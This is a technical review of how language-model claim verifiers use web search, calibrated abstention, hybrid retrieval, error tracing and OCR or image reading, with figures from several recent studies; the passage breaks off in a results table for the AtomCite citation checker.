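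With search, average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but correct abstention on unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Xie and colleagues report these changes as 24.0% and 12.8%, which are relative changes. Similarly, the system built by Pavlíček and colleagues recognised far fewer claims with insufficient evidence when it could search all of Wikipedia.

A likely cause is that few pages state that something is unknown. Only 13–22% of the documents that the models retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that the question had no answer. Models correctly abstained 89–99% of the time when all the retrieved documents indicated this, but only 16–20% of the time when every document seemed to support some answer. The questions in these groups also differed, so the documents may not explain the whole gap.

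To measure waste, Xie and colleagues count tokens per correct response:

cost = (tokens generated + 0.25 · tokens read + 500 · searches) / correct responses

On average, search doubled the cost per correct response, from 382 to 765, with correct abstentions counted as correct responses. The cost was 3.6 times as high with a noisy web collection that excluded Wikipedia as with an up-to-date copy of Wikipedia, because the models kept searching. When the researchers gradually raised the search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini, its accuracy levelled off at about seven searches, while its correct abstentions kept declining.

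A prompt instruction telling six of the models that they could abstain raised correct abstention from 50.2% to 60.2% and lowered the cost from 733 to 555. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 1.5 points.

### Routing by confidence

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, use the verifier's own uncertainty to choose among memory, search and abstention:

1. The verifier reads a question and an answer and gives a first verdict, true or false, without tools.
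2. A program takes the probability p that the model assigned to "true" and computes the uncertainty U₁ = −p·ln p − (1 − p)·ln(1 − p). This is 0.06 when p is 0.99 and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when p is 0.5.
3. If U₁ is at or below a threshold t₁, the first verdict stands.
4. Otherwise, the program searches the web for the question and adds the titles and snippets of the top three results to the prompt. The verifier gives a second verdict, with uncertainty U₂.
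5. If U₂ is at or below a second threshold t₂, the second verdict stands. If not, the verifier abstains.

The thresholds come from a calibration set, a sample of answers already labelled correct or incorrect. For any pair of thresholds, the program counts the verdicts that would stand and the errors among them. The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to put a confidence limit on a proportion, turns these two counts into an upper limit R⁺ on the true error rate R:

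Pr( R(t₁, t₂) ≤ R⁺(t₁, t₂) ) ≥ 1 − δ

With δ = 0.05, the limit holds with at least 95% confidence. The developer sets a maximum error rate α, and the program picks the pair that keeps the most verdicts with R⁺ at or below α.

Strict limits need a lot of data. Even if every verdict that stands is correct, meeting a 5% target takes at least 59 of them. With 59, R⁺ is 1 − 0.05^(1/59), or 4.95%, while with 58 it is 5.03%.

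R counts false passes and false fails together, so a verifier could meet a 10% limit even if all its errors were false passes. This would matter to a developer who uses its verdicts as a training reward.

### What the guarantee rests on

The guarantee assumes that later claims are drawn independently from the same distribution as the calibration set, and that each search returns what it would have returned during calibration. A new topic, answering model or verifier breaks these assumptions and requires a new calibration.

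The web also changes. Badshah and colleagues repeated their searches after about three months for two question sets. The average overlap between the old and new top three pages was 0.47 on one set and 0.40 on the other (1 would mean identical pages). The error rate stayed below the limit even with the old thresholds.

The way the program picks the thresholds is a more serious weakness. The formula holds for a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the program compares up to a million pairs on 1,000 calibration answers and keeps the one that looks best, which may be partly due to luck. A strict correction divides δ by the number of pairs, but the main results don't use it. Their average error rate stayed at or below α in every combination tested, which is encouraging but doesn't guarantee the same result in other settings.

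The correction can sharply reduce coverage, the share of answers that get a verdict. This table shows Qwen3-8B checking its own answers, with coverage at α = 20%. All figures are percentages.

| Question set | Accuracy from memory | Accuracy after search | Coverage, memory only | Coverage, with routing | Coverage, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 71 | 84 | 59 | 100 | 93 |
| Natural Questions | 54 | 79 | 7 | 82 | 5 |
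| PopQA | 44 | 88 | 3 | 100 | 100 |
| HotpotQA | 58 | 76 | 5 | 74 | 30 |

The correction is stricter than necessary because neighbouring thresholds keep almost the same verdicts. The coverage achievable with a valid guarantee lies between the values in the last two columns.

The guarantee also depends on the labels. In these experiments, another language model labeled each answer by comparing it with reference answers, so α limits disagreement with that model's labels. When the researchers required an exact text match instead, one verifier's coverage on Natural Questions at α = 15% fell from 56% to zero.

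### What routing achieved

Search raised accuracy for every verifier on every question set. However, a 20% limit is lenient. At a 5% limit, Qwen3-8B gave verdicts on only 12% of its TriviaQA answers and almost none on the other three sets.

Some of the high coverage doesn't depend on routing. On PopQA, Qwen3-8B was wrong only 12% of the time after a search, so searching for every answer would also have met the 20% limit. Badshah and colleagues don't report coverage for a verifier that always searches. The clearest benefit of routing is therefore fewer searches, and how many it saves depends on the verifier. On TriviaQA at the 20% limit, Qwen3-14B settled 45% of answers from memory, while Qwen3-4B settled only 9%. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, all the verifiers relied mostly on search.

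The retrieved evidence also accounts for less of the gain than the table suggests. In one control, the verifier got the second prompt with no search results. Coverage on HotpotQA reached 57%, compared with 5% for memory alone and 74% with real results, so much of the gain on that dataset may come from the second prompt itself. Badshah and colleagues write that the controls without retrieval reached at most 7%, which contradicts their figure for this control.

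They sort the errors that remain after a search into four classes, without giving counts:

- Off-topic results: the question is ambiguous, and the search misses the relevant pages.
- Insufficient evidence: the snippets are on the right subject but lack the deciding fact.
- Faulty reasoning: the fact is in the snippets, but the verifier still gets the verdict wrong, for example by rejecting an answer because its wording differs.
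- Disputed labels: the answer means nearly the same as the reference, but the label marks it as wrong.

Better search could reduce the first two classes, and opening full pages might help with the second. The fourth is at least partly a fault in the answer key.

Routing by confidence can also miss errors that the model makes confidently. In one example, Qwen3-14B accepted the claim that Steve Carell voiced a character in *SpongeBob SquarePants* and called it a well-documented fact. The search results named Johnny Depp, and the second verdict was correct. If the first verdict's uncertainty had been below t₁, there would have been no search. The threshold limits how often such errors are accepted but can't identify them.

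### A rule for routing claims

Together, these experiments support the following procedure, although none of them tested all of it at once.

1. **Screen out claims that no search can settle.** Abstain on claims about the future, and ask for missing context. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, models with search abstained correctly on only 22% of questions that lacked context, so the screening should come before the search.
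2. **Match the tool to the claim.** Run code to check difficult programs, and search for facts. Use no tool where the verifier is already almost always right, as on the simple programming tasks in the study by Findeis and colleagues.
3. **Test the verifier's memory on labelled claims.** If it does little better than guessing, search every time. Qwen3-8B's 44% on PopQA is a clear case. Otherwise, let a verdict from memory stand only when its uncertainty is below a calibrated threshold.
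4. **Write specific queries and stop after about three rounds.** This follows the TALE results. The best stopping point may differ for other models and sources.
5. **Apply a separate threshold after the search, and abstain above it.** Search made Qwen3-8B more uncertain on 14–29% of answers, depending on the question set, so a search shouldn't lead automatically to a verdict.
6. **Calibrate on enough labelled claims, and repeat after any change of topic, model or source.** When Badshah and colleagues cut the calibration set from 1,000 answers to 200, coverage on HotpotQA at the 20% limit fell from 74% to 55%.

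## Searching a long document, and telling search errors from judgement errors

A verifier that searches must pick a few passages from a document of hundreds of pages, or from a collection of millions. If its verdict is wrong, either it never received the deciding passage, or it received the passage and still decided wrongly. A developer who looks only at accuracy can't tell these cases apart, and may try to improve a search engine that already works.

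### From a query to an evidence packet

Most systems first cut the text into passages of a few sentences or paragraphs. Keyword search ranks these passages by the words they share with the query. Its standard formula, BM25, adds up a score for each query word:

score = Σ rarity · f · (k + 1) / (f + k · (1 − w + w · length / average length))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, and rarity is higher for words that few passages contain. The constant w sets how strongly the formula penalises long passages. The constant k limits the effect of repetition, because the fraction never exceeds k + 1 however often the word occurs. Keyword search finds rare names and exact numbers well, but a query for "physician" misses a passage that uses "doctor" instead.

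Embedding search, which ARM-Thinker uses to find pages, handles such paraphrases better because it compares lists of numbers instead of words. But it can miss exact details, since two product codes that differ by one digit may get nearly the same numbers.

Many systems run both searches and merge the results. The two kinds of score aren't on the same scale, so a common method called reciprocal rank fusion ignores the scores and uses only each passage's place in the two lists. In the version that Pavlíček and colleagues use, the merged score is

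Σ 1 / (60 + r)

where r is the passage's place in a list, counting the first place as 0. They illustrate search problems with an invented claim, "The founder of Acme was born in France", which takes three passages to verify. The table adds a distracting passage about a shop and made-up places in the two lists.

| Passage | Keyword place | Embedding place | Merged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira founded Acme | 1 | 0 | 1/61 + 1/60 = 0.0331 |
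| Acme opened a shop in France | 0 | 2 | 1/60 + 1/62 = 0.0328 |
| Mira was born in Alder | 6 | 4 | 1/66 + 1/64 = 0.0308 |
| Alder is a city in France | 3 | not listed | 1/63 = 0.0159 |

The passage about Alder comes last because only one search found it. If each list holds 40 passages, a passage on only one list ranks below every passage on both, because last place on both lists scores 2/99, or 0.020, while first place on only one scores 1/60, or 0.017.

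Another way to merge the searches is to put their scores on the same scale and take a weighted sum. Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs for Scientific Claim Verification*, tested this on 166 scientific claims. Keyword search put at least one relevant sentence in the top five for 154 claims, embedding search for 155, and the weighted sum for 156. This advantage is tiny, and they chose the weights on the same claims. Each search was also easy because it covered a single abstract.

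A reranker then reorders the merged results. This model takes the claim and one passage together and scores the passage's relevance. It is usually more accurate than comparing two separately computed lists of numbers, but it is too slow for millions of passages, so systems run it only on the best candidates (40 in the study by Pavlíček and colleagues).

Finally, a program fills the evidence packet with passages, starting from the top of the list. Pavlíček and colleagues allow up to 2,400 characters per passage, so their 16,000-character packet holds only six full-length passages.

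Giving a verifier more retrieved text costs more and may not help much. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) checked claims in research reports against the web pages the reports cite. When the verifier received four chunks of about 1,000 tokens instead of two, accuracy rose from 77.0% to 79.3%, and the cost rose from $0.95 to $1.28 per thousand claims. The percentages match 67 and 69 correct verdicts out of 87, so the improvement seems to come from two claims. Human checkers had marked 82 of those 87 claims as supported, so a verifier that always answered "supported" would have been more accurate than either setting.

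### Why one query can miss a link

Checking the claim about Acme's founder requires a chain of three facts: Mira founded Acme, she was born in Alder, and Alder is in France. The passage about Alder shares only the word "France" with the claim, as do thousands of other passages in a large collection. A reranker doesn't solve this, because it also compares each passage with the claim. Alder's location seems relevant only to someone who already knows Mira was born there.

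A second query, "Which country is Alder in?", would find the missing passage, but adding it can push out another one. Suppose the packet has room for three passages, and the first search filled it with those about the founder, the shop and Mira's birthplace. After the second search finds "Alder is a city in France", the program ranks all the candidates against the original claim again. The new passage mentions France, so it may outrank "Mira was born in Alder", which mentions neither France nor Acme. The packet would then show which country Alder is in, but no longer that Mira was born there.

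### Ways to control the search

Pavlíček and colleagues compared these ways of deciding what to search for:

- **Single search:** the claim itself is the only query.
- **Sufficiency check:** after each search, the model decides whether the packet is enough to settle the claim. If not, it names the missing fact and writes a query for it, with a limit of three searches.
- **Planned questions:** the model writes up to three questions before searching. It searches for each one, then writes one follow-up query for each question that is still open.
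- **Agent:** at each step, the model chooses to search by keyword, embedding or both, to read passages, to rerank them, or to finish. It can make up to twelve decisions and six searches per claim, and it has to read a passage before adding it to the packet.

They also tested chained questions, where the answer to one question becomes part of the next. For the Acme claim, the model would first have to find the name Mira, with a quotation from a source, and then ask where Mira was born. The method also keeps the passages of a chain together in the packet. It scored 14 to 23 points below a single search, although it should suit such claims. The small model often failed to produce a valid plan or quotation, and Pavlíček and colleagues counted those failures as errors even when the verifier still gave a verdict. This version was unreliable, but a stronger model might do better.

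Other recent verifiers use similar designs. The one in *MedSNIP* (2026) checks medical claims and searches again, for up to five rounds, whenever it abstains or has low confidence. *VeriFin* (2026) describes a verifier that plans its search of company filings by listing the figures needed to check a claim and writing a query for each. The search gives extra weight to exact matches with table row labels.

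A sufficiency check works only if the model detects when evidence is missing. In *DeepSciVerify*, Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues (2026) check whether a cited paper supports a claim. Their system reads the abstract first and searches the full text only if the verifier abstains. The abstract was enough for 67% of claims. When they tested models on abstracts alone, GPT-5.4 correctly abstained on 81% of the claims that the abstract couldn't settle, compared with 56% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but GPT-5.4 also abstained on 33% of supported claims. They chose GPT-5.4 for the first step because an unnecessary abstention there only leads to a search of the full text, whereas a premature verdict ends the check.

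### Reading the whole document

If a document fits in the model's context window, the verifier can read all of it and skip the search. *PaperAsk* (2025) found that chatbots failed 12–18% of the time when they checked claims against papers through their web interfaces, compared with 1–3% for models that received the full text directly. The chatbots tended to read the abstract first and stop if it seemed to contain an answer. This may not explain the whole gap, because the web interfaces may have differed from direct access in other ways too.

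Long inputs can also cause errors. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, placed the evidence for a claim at different points in irrelevant text about llamas. On one set of claims, Qwen2.5-7B was right 62% of the time from memory and 82% with the evidence alone. With the evidence in the middle of 16,000 tokens, it was right only 52% of the time, which is worse than from memory. Accuracy was generally higher when the evidence came near the beginning or end. The larger Qwen3-32B was much less sensitive to length and position.

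In *PARSER*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) split a document into chunks of 4,096 tokens and assign a small model to read each one. A lead model that never sees the document sends a query to all the readers at once, then uses their findings to write the next query. As documents grew from 7,000 to 896,000 tokens, accuracy on questions that need several facts barely changed, from 85.7% to 85.4%. When the same lead model queried a single reader that had the whole document, accuracy fell from 83.9% to 53.1%. PARSER avoids the problem in the Acme example because every new query goes to every chunk, so no chunk drops out.

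Stronger models lose less accuracy on long inputs. In the same tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro read the whole document at its highest reasoning setting, and its accuracy fell only from 82.0% to 78.9%. The tests measured question answering, and results for judging claims may differ.

*Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) compared whole-document reading with search for checking claims about research papers. On 500 claims taken from the papers themselves, OpenAI's o4-mini accepted 86.6% when it read the whole paper. It did worse with passages from keyword search (81.8%) and better with passages from embedding search and a reranker (90.4%). Every claim was supported, so the test measures only false fails, and a verifier that accepted everything would score 100%.

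The main Peerify benchmark, a set of 800 claims from peer reviews, is much harder. On 300 of these claims with human-checked labels, no combination of five models and four search methods scored above 34.0%, while always answering "partially supported" would have scored 35.7%. Better search may not be enough to fix this, because the labels depend on discussions between authors and reviewers that the verifier doesn't see.

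A model can also read the whole text and pick out passages for a second model to judge. Sadeghi and colleagues tried this in place of embedding search, and their system's score fell from 86.7 to 83.3, a difference of about three claims in a test set of 91. A model that selects evidence may reword it, so *Understanding before verifying* (2026) uses a program to match each sentence the model returns to a sentence in the source, first looking for identical text and then for shared words.

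### What more searching achieved

Pavlíček and colleagues tested their search methods on 293 claims: 100 from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0 and 100 from AVeriTeC. People wrote the FEVER 2.0 claims to be difficult for verifiers, while AVeriTeC contains real-world claims. Qwen 3.5, an open model with nine billion parameters, controlled the searches and gave the verdicts.

The system checked each claim twice. It first searched a small store containing only evidence selected by human annotators: 46 passages for FEVER, 52 for FEVER 2.0, and one to ten question-answer pairs per AVeriTeC claim. It then searched all of Wikipedia or, for AVeriTeC, an average of about 550,000 passages per claim from archived web pages. The table gives accuracy in per cent and model calls per claim, first for the small store and then for the full store.

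| Search method | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Calls per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 81 → 62 | 74 → 57 | 65 → 36 | about 1 → about 1 |
| Sufficiency check | 81 → 65 | 69 → 56 | 65 → 34 | 2.1–2.5 → 2.3–2.7 |
| Planned questions | 81 → 63 | 70 → 57 | 64 → 37 | 4.4–4.6 → 4.6 |
| Agent | 80 → 66 | 67 → 52 | 65 → 42 | 4.3–7.2 → 7.7–10.9 |

With the small stores, a single search put the complete evidence in the packet for 226 of the 228 claims that had any, so there was almost no evidence left for further searches to find. The agent made four to seven calls per claim but was no more accurate than the single search on any of the three sets.

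With the full stores, the single search lost 17 to 29 points, and none of the other methods recovered the loss. The single search failed to deliver complete evidence for 19 Wikipedia claims, although the store contained all of it. The sufficiency check and the planned questions completed the evidence for at most three more claims in each set. The agent searched the most but delivered complete evidence for 24 fewer Wikipedia claims than the single search, partly because it left out passages it had found.

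The agent still scored higher than the single search on FEVER and AVeriTeC. Its six-point lead on AVeriTeC has a 95% interval from −3 to +15, so it could easily be due to chance. Part of the lead came from claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence, which the agent judged correctly more often. Pavlíček and colleagues then compared the two methods on 714 new Wikipedia claims. The agent made almost nine calls per claim and was right on 54.2% of them, compared with 55.7% for the single search.

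The losses had different causes on Wikipedia and AVeriTeC. On Wikipedia, the single search made 27 errors on claims with known evidence, whether the store was small or full. Nearly all the loss came from firm verdicts on claims labelled "not enough information".

On AVeriTeC, the text also changed. The small stores contained answers written by annotators, which sometimes state the fact-checker's conclusion, while the full stores contained the original web pages. The 29-point loss therefore reflects harder reading as well as harder searching. Missing pages don't fully explain the loss, because correct verdicts also halved, from 26 to 13, on the 39 claims whose collections held every cited page. The single search returned all the cited pages for only six of these claims.

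### Errors after the evidence arrived

With the small stores, the single search led to a final verdict of "not enough information" on 34 claims that were in fact supported or refuted. The packet contained the complete evidence for 33 of them. The verifier abstained on 15 of those 33. On the other 18, it gave a firm verdict, which an automatic rule replaced with an abstention.

The verifier often abstained because it required more explicit evidence than the annotators did. For example, one claim was that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is a horror film. The annotators considered this refuted because the evidence described the film as science fiction, but the verifier reasoned that a film can be both. In four cases the evidence showed that a story came from a satirical or fake news site, and the verifier didn't accept this as settling whether the event had happened. In four others, it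 didn't take a final step such as dividing two numbers to check a percentage. Claude, Anthropic's model, proposed these categories, and no person checked them independently.

The 18 overturned verdicts resulted from validation rules, which a program applies after the verifier replies. The reply includes a verdict, a judgement of whether each passage supports or refutes the claim, and an estimate of how much of the claim the evidence covers. If the verdict breaks a rule, the program changes it to "not enough information". This table shows what the rules did across all 293 claims:

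| Rule | Requirement | Verdicts overturned | Correct verdicts lost | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching passage | At least one passage that the verifier marked as pointing the same way as its verdict, with confidence of at least 0.6 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Coverage | For "supported", evidence that covers what the claim asserts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict | A verdict of "conflicting evidence" when passages point both ways, and only then | 5 | 0 | 3 |
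| Attribution | For claims about what someone said, evidence of the speaker, the statement and its time | 10 | 7 | 1 |

The remaining nine verdicts were wrong both before and after the change. The rules did little net harm on the Wikipedia claims, but on AVeriTeC they lowered the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65, one fewer than a system would get by always answering "refuted".

The attribution rule did the most damage, partly because a list of verbs triggers it. It triggered a review of a claim that 35% of revenue "goes to states" because "states" matched a verb of speaking. It also triggered a review of a claim that the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County "had been declared" by a certain date. The verifier had refuted this claim using a passage that reported no confirmed cases on that date, and the review withdrew the verdict.

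The Labor Day claim shows a different weakness. The verifier's verdict contradicted its own reasoning, and although the matching-passage rule detected this, the program could only replace the verdict with an abstention. The same thing happened with four other claims, and in all five cases the verifier's marks on the passages pointed to the correct verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues also gave fixed evidence packets to ten models and found 27 such contradictions across eight of them. Following the marks would have given the correct verdict in 19 of the 27 cases. A developer could therefore recover some correct verdicts by asking the verifier to resolve the contradiction, though following the marks automatically would also introduce errors.

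The same ten models differed widely in how often they ended up with "not enough information" on claims that were supported or refuted, from 17 to 82 out of 215. Larger models didn't always do this less often, as the nine-billion-parameter Qwen model did it on 17 claims and the 122-billion-parameter one on 28. The researchers didn't check whether these packets contained complete evidence, so some of the abstentions may have been justified.

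Requiring two models to agree can also remove correct verdicts. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues gave 2,035 scientific claims to a language model and to a smaller model that compares the claim with one sentence at a time. The system abstained when the two disagreed. The best language model, Qwen3 8B, had a macro-F1 of 0.79 alone and 0.74 with the agreement rule. Macro-F1 averages a score for each type of verdict, so rare types count as much as common ones. The smaller model scored only 0.32 alone, so it was often the one in error when the two disagreed.

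A rule that makes a verifier abstain more often can still be worthwhile if false passes do serious harm, or if readers need to see the passage behind every verdict. But a developer has to measure how many correct verdicts the rule removes.

### Different verdicts on identical requests

Pavlíček and colleagues ran the single search twice on the small stores, with settings that should have made the model's output repeatable. The verifier received the same request for all 293 claims, yet it changed its verdict on 20 of them. Seven verdicts went from right to wrong, four went from wrong to right, and nine changed from one wrong verdict to another. The number of correct verdicts changed by only one in each set, so total accuracy did not reflect most of these changes. With the full stores, the verifier changed its verdict on 32 of 292 identical requests.

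They suspect that the server's reuse of stored results from earlier requests contributes, but they didn't isolate the cause. When they kept a single copy of the model loaded throughout a later run, the changes became less frequent but didn't disappear.

This variation can look like an effect of the search method. With the small stores, 22 verdicts were right after the single search and wrong after the sufficiency check or the planned questions, or the reverse. In 21 of those cases, the verifier received the same request both times, so the search method can't have caused the change. The apparent five-point loss from the sufficiency check on FEVER 2.0 is therefore almost entirely noise.

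In the later run with one loaded copy of the model, the sufficiency check corrected seven verdicts on the full stores and made one correct verdict wrong. This is weak evidence that follow-up searches can help, though with more than twice as many calls.

The study has other limits. One small model did all the searching, and a larger one might plan better. The developers had already used the 293 claims while building the system, which could have affected the scores and the comparisons between methods. With about 100 claims per set, the significance test could have missed net benefits smaller than about 8 to 12 claims.

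### Finding the step that failed

The method that Pavlíček and colleagues used to trace errors is useful even where their results don't carry over. For each wrong verdict on a claim with known evidence, they looked for the first point at which some of that evidence was missing. These are their counts for the single search, with likely repairs added:

| First problem | Small stores | Full stores | Likely repair |
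|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence not in the store | 0 | 37 | Add sources |
| Evidence in the store, but the search missed it | 0 | 28 | Change the queries or the search method |
| Search found the evidence, but the packet left some out | 2 | 3 | Change the selection or enlarge the packet |
| System failed to return a usable result | 4 | 2 | Fix the output format or time limits |
| Complete evidence in the packet, wrong verdict | 56 | 20 | Examine the verifier and the rules |

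For AVeriTeC's full stores, a packet counts as "complete" if it included a passage from every cited page, even if that passage was not the relevant one.

A developer can apply the method like this:

1. Collect several hundred claims with known verdicts and known evidence, and don't use them during development. Include claims that the available sources can't settle.
2. For each claim, save the search results, the final packet, the verifier's full reply and the final verdict.
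3. Send the same packets to the verifier twice. If two search methods differ by no more than these two runs do, treat the difference as noise.
4. For each wrong verdict on a claim with known evidence, find the first problem in the table.
5. If the packet was complete, look at the verdict before any rules were applied. If it was correct, a rule caused the error. If it was wrong, read the reasoning to see whether the verifier contradicted itself, refused a reasonable inference or worked from garbled page text.
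6. If evidence was missing, add the known passages to the packet by hand and run the verifier again. A correct verdict suggests that the search was at fault. If the verdict is still wrong, better search alone wouldn't have fixed it. This test is needed because a missing passage doesn't always cause the error, since other passages may be enough to settle the claim.
7. If the verifier gave a firm verdict on a claim labelled "not enough information", ask a person to check the passages it cited. The verifier may have overreached, or it may have found evidence that the annotators missed.

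## Reading a page as text or as an image

A verifier may receive a page as text copied out of the PDF, as text produced by OCR (optical character recognition, which turns the image of a page into text), or as an image. Even when a search finds the right page, each of these versions can lose or change a detail that decides the verdict.

### From the PDF to the evidence packet

A PDF exported from a word processor usually contains embedded text, which a program can copy character by character. The file often doesn't record the reading order or which table column a number belongs to, so the program has to infer both from the positions of the characters. Embedded text can also include words that aren't visible on the page.

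A scanned PDF may contain only pictures. *A Hybrid Architecture for Multi-Stage Claim Document Understanding* (2026) describes a system for insurance documents that handles them in a typical way:

1. A program splits the PDF into one image per page and resizes the images.
2. A detection model finds the areas that contain text.
3. A recognition model turns each area into characters.
4. The system can then compare the result with the output of a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input.

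Many systems also reconstruct the layout by putting columns in reading order and rebuilding tables. Some newer models do all of this at once. *GutenOCR* (2026) describes models that turn a page's pixels directly into text or markup. Its own model returns text with boxes marking its position on the page. A verifier could use such a box to crop the original image and check the reading.

The last option is to give the verifier the page image. This avoids transcription errors, but the verifier has to read the small print itself, sometimes from a reduced image like the ones ARM-Thinker's page tools return.

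### How a small error reverses a verdict

The examples in this table are invented:

| On the page | After parsing | Claim | Correct verdict | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net result: (4.2) million | Net result: 4.2 million | The company made a loss | Supported | Refuted |
| The policy does not cover floods | The policy does cover floods | The policy covers floods | Refuted | Supported |
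| Sales: 2023 blank, 2024 12, 2025 15 | Sales: 2023 12, 2024 15, 2025 blank | Sales were 15 in 2024 | Refuted | Supported |

Accountants often write negative numbers in parentheses, so losing the parentheses turns a loss into a profit. In the last row, the parser skipped an empty cell, and both values moved one column to the left. The verifier has little chance of detecting any of these errors because the altered text looks normal.

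The risk is greater when the system that wrote the answer used the same faulty text. That system would report a profit of 4.2 million, and the verifier would find the same profit in its evidence packet. Checking the page image gives the verifier a partly independent look at the source.

A page's formatting can matter as much as its characters. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) describes a contract that sets a delivery deadline of 60 days and a penalty of $2,000 per day. The earlier terms, 90 days and $5,000, are still on the page but crossed out. The OCR system read every character correctly but dropped the strikethrough, leaving "ninety (90) sixty (60) days" and "$5,000 $2,000 per day". Given this text, the language model couldn't determine which terms applied and attributed the conflict to drafting errors.

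### Grading errors by their consequences

Developers often score a transcription by its similarity to the correct text, but on a page of 3,000 characters, a lost minus sign lowers character similarity by only about 0.03%. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 4,317 pages that grades errors by how much harm they could do. A critical error, such as a flipped negation, a lost minus sign or values shifted into the wrong column, must lower an otherwise perfect score by at least 10 points out of 100. A major error, such as a missing value, must lower it by at least 5 points, and a minor error, such as a typo, by between 1 and 25. Harmless changes, such as a different table format, should not lower the score.

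For most kinds of content, the final score is

S = min(m, c)

Here m measures how much of the page the parser recovered, and c is 1 minus the penalties for the errors found, with a minimum of 0. If a parser recovers 98% of a page but has penalties of 0.30, it scores 0.70. In one example, Mistral's OCR system added a table of percentages that wasn't on the page. An older measure gave its output 98.6 points, the same score it gave a correct transcription, while ParseBench-2 gave it 58.7.

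Current parsers still make critical errors often. These are results for four of the systems:

| System | Text score | Table score | Critical errors per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaParse (Agentic Plus) | 90.3 | 94.6 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92.7 | 94.1 | 0.75 |
| GPT-6.1 terra (low) | 87.4 | 92.2 | 0.78 |
| Azure Document Intelligence | 79.8 | 77.6 | 1.64 |

The error counts also cover formatting, charts and forms. An error affects a verdict only if it changes the evidence for the claim, so 0.63 errors per page doesn't mean that 63% of verdicts are at risk.

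Parsers differ even more on crossed-out text. On a set of pages chosen to test it, Reducto's r-1 parser scored 95.5 and Extend's Parse Light scored 13.9. A developer who checks contracts should therefore test parsers on crossed-out text instead of relying on an overall score.

Doulcet and colleagues work for LlamaIndex, the company that makes LlamaParse, which ranks first overall. They also chose the severity levels using their own judgement, and they haven't yet tested whether a better score leads to better answers.

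### How OCR errors spread into search and answers

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in an early study, *OCR Hinders RAG*. They collected 8,561 page images and 8,498 questions, then compared text from OCR systems with transcriptions that people had corrected. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a vision-language model, produced the most useful OCR text. Replacing the corrected text with its output lowered the score for finding the evidence from 70.0 to 59.2, the score for answering from the right page from 43.9 to 37.5, and the score for both steps together from 36.1 to 31.1, a relative loss of 14%.

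The system scored 36.1 even with corrected text, so it had other weaknesses too. It used small language models from 2024, and the size of the loss may differ with current models.

When Zhang and colleagues deliberately added recognition errors, severe levels of error cut the performance of most search methods and language models by nearly half. Performance fell for both keyword and embedding search. Changes to formatting alone did little harm to performance on questions about plain text, but did more harm on questions about tables, formulas and charts.

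Recognizing characters more accurately didn't always improve search. Text from the OCR system MinerU needed fewer corrections than text from Marker, another OCR system, but the search score was 50.1 with MinerU and 56.6 with Marker.

Sun and colleagues tested ten newer OCR systems on 570 difficult business documents. PaddleOCR-VL had the highest average score, 78.2, below the 92.9 it had scored on an established benchmark. They then measured how much accuracy GPT-5 lost when it answered from PaddleOCR-VL's text instead of a correct transcription.

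On very wide or very long pages, such as project charts and receipts, the share of evidence found and accuracy both fell by 20 to 22 points, so the main problem was in the search. On documents where colour, underlining or crossing-out carries meaning, the share of evidence found fell by 11 points and accuracy by 41. The search usually found the right passage in these documents, but the passage had lost the formatting that the question depended on.

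Context can make up for some misread characters. On pages with watermarks, the OCR systems averaged about 80% character accuracy, but GPT-5 answered about 90% of the questions correctly. The comparison is rough because the two percentages measure different things, but it suggests that a model can often work out a damaged word from the words around it, while it has no such clue when a strikethrough is missing.

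The exact figures may not be reliable. Sun and colleagues write that perfect transcriptions led to 100% accuracy in every category, but elsewhere they give an average of 89.76% for GPT-5 with correct text.

### AtomCite: separate checks of text and image

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AtomCite*, built a verifier that uses both versions of a page. It takes an answer in which each claim cites a page of a document, decides whether the cited page supports the claim, and tries to repair bad citations. Because the page number is given, search errors can't affect the verdict. AtomCite works like this:

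1. A program splits the answer into claims and pairs each one with its cited page.
2. A language model checks the claim against the OCR text of that page. A separate call checks it against the page image.
3. A program combines the two results.
4. If the cited page doesn't support the claim, the model looks for support on the two pages before it and the two pages after it.
5. A program keeps the citation, changes its page number or removes the claim.

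AtomCite uses the nearby pages only to suggest a correction. If a claim cites page 11 but the evidence is on page 12, the verdict on the citation stays negative, and AtomCite proposes page 12 instead. The code keeps the verdict separate from the suggestion, so this doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

These are the rules for combining the checks:

| Text check | Image check | Outcome |
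|---|---|---|
| Supports the claim | Supports the claim | Keep the citation |
| Finds no support | Supports the claim | Follow the image and keep the citation |
| Supports the claim | Finds no support | Follow the image, then search nearby pages |
| One check supports the claim | The other contradicts it | Keep the claim and flag the conflict |

Qian and colleagues chose to follow the image because OCR often misses stamps, handwriting and the structure of tables. They set this rule before scoring any results.

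### Results on 928 constructed citations

The main test set, DocCite-Syn, contains 928 claims about scanned forms, letters, reports and tables. The cited page supports 318 of them. Another 362 cite the wrong page, 113 are only partly supported, 82 are invented, and 53 contain a changed name or number. A program searched each document to confirm, for example, that a changed number appeared nowhere in it.

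The table gives accuracy in per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The last column is the share of supported claims that the verifiers accepted.

| Method | Gemini | Claude | GPT | Supported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain OCR text | 84.5 | 84.8 | 83.7 | 58.5–63.5 |
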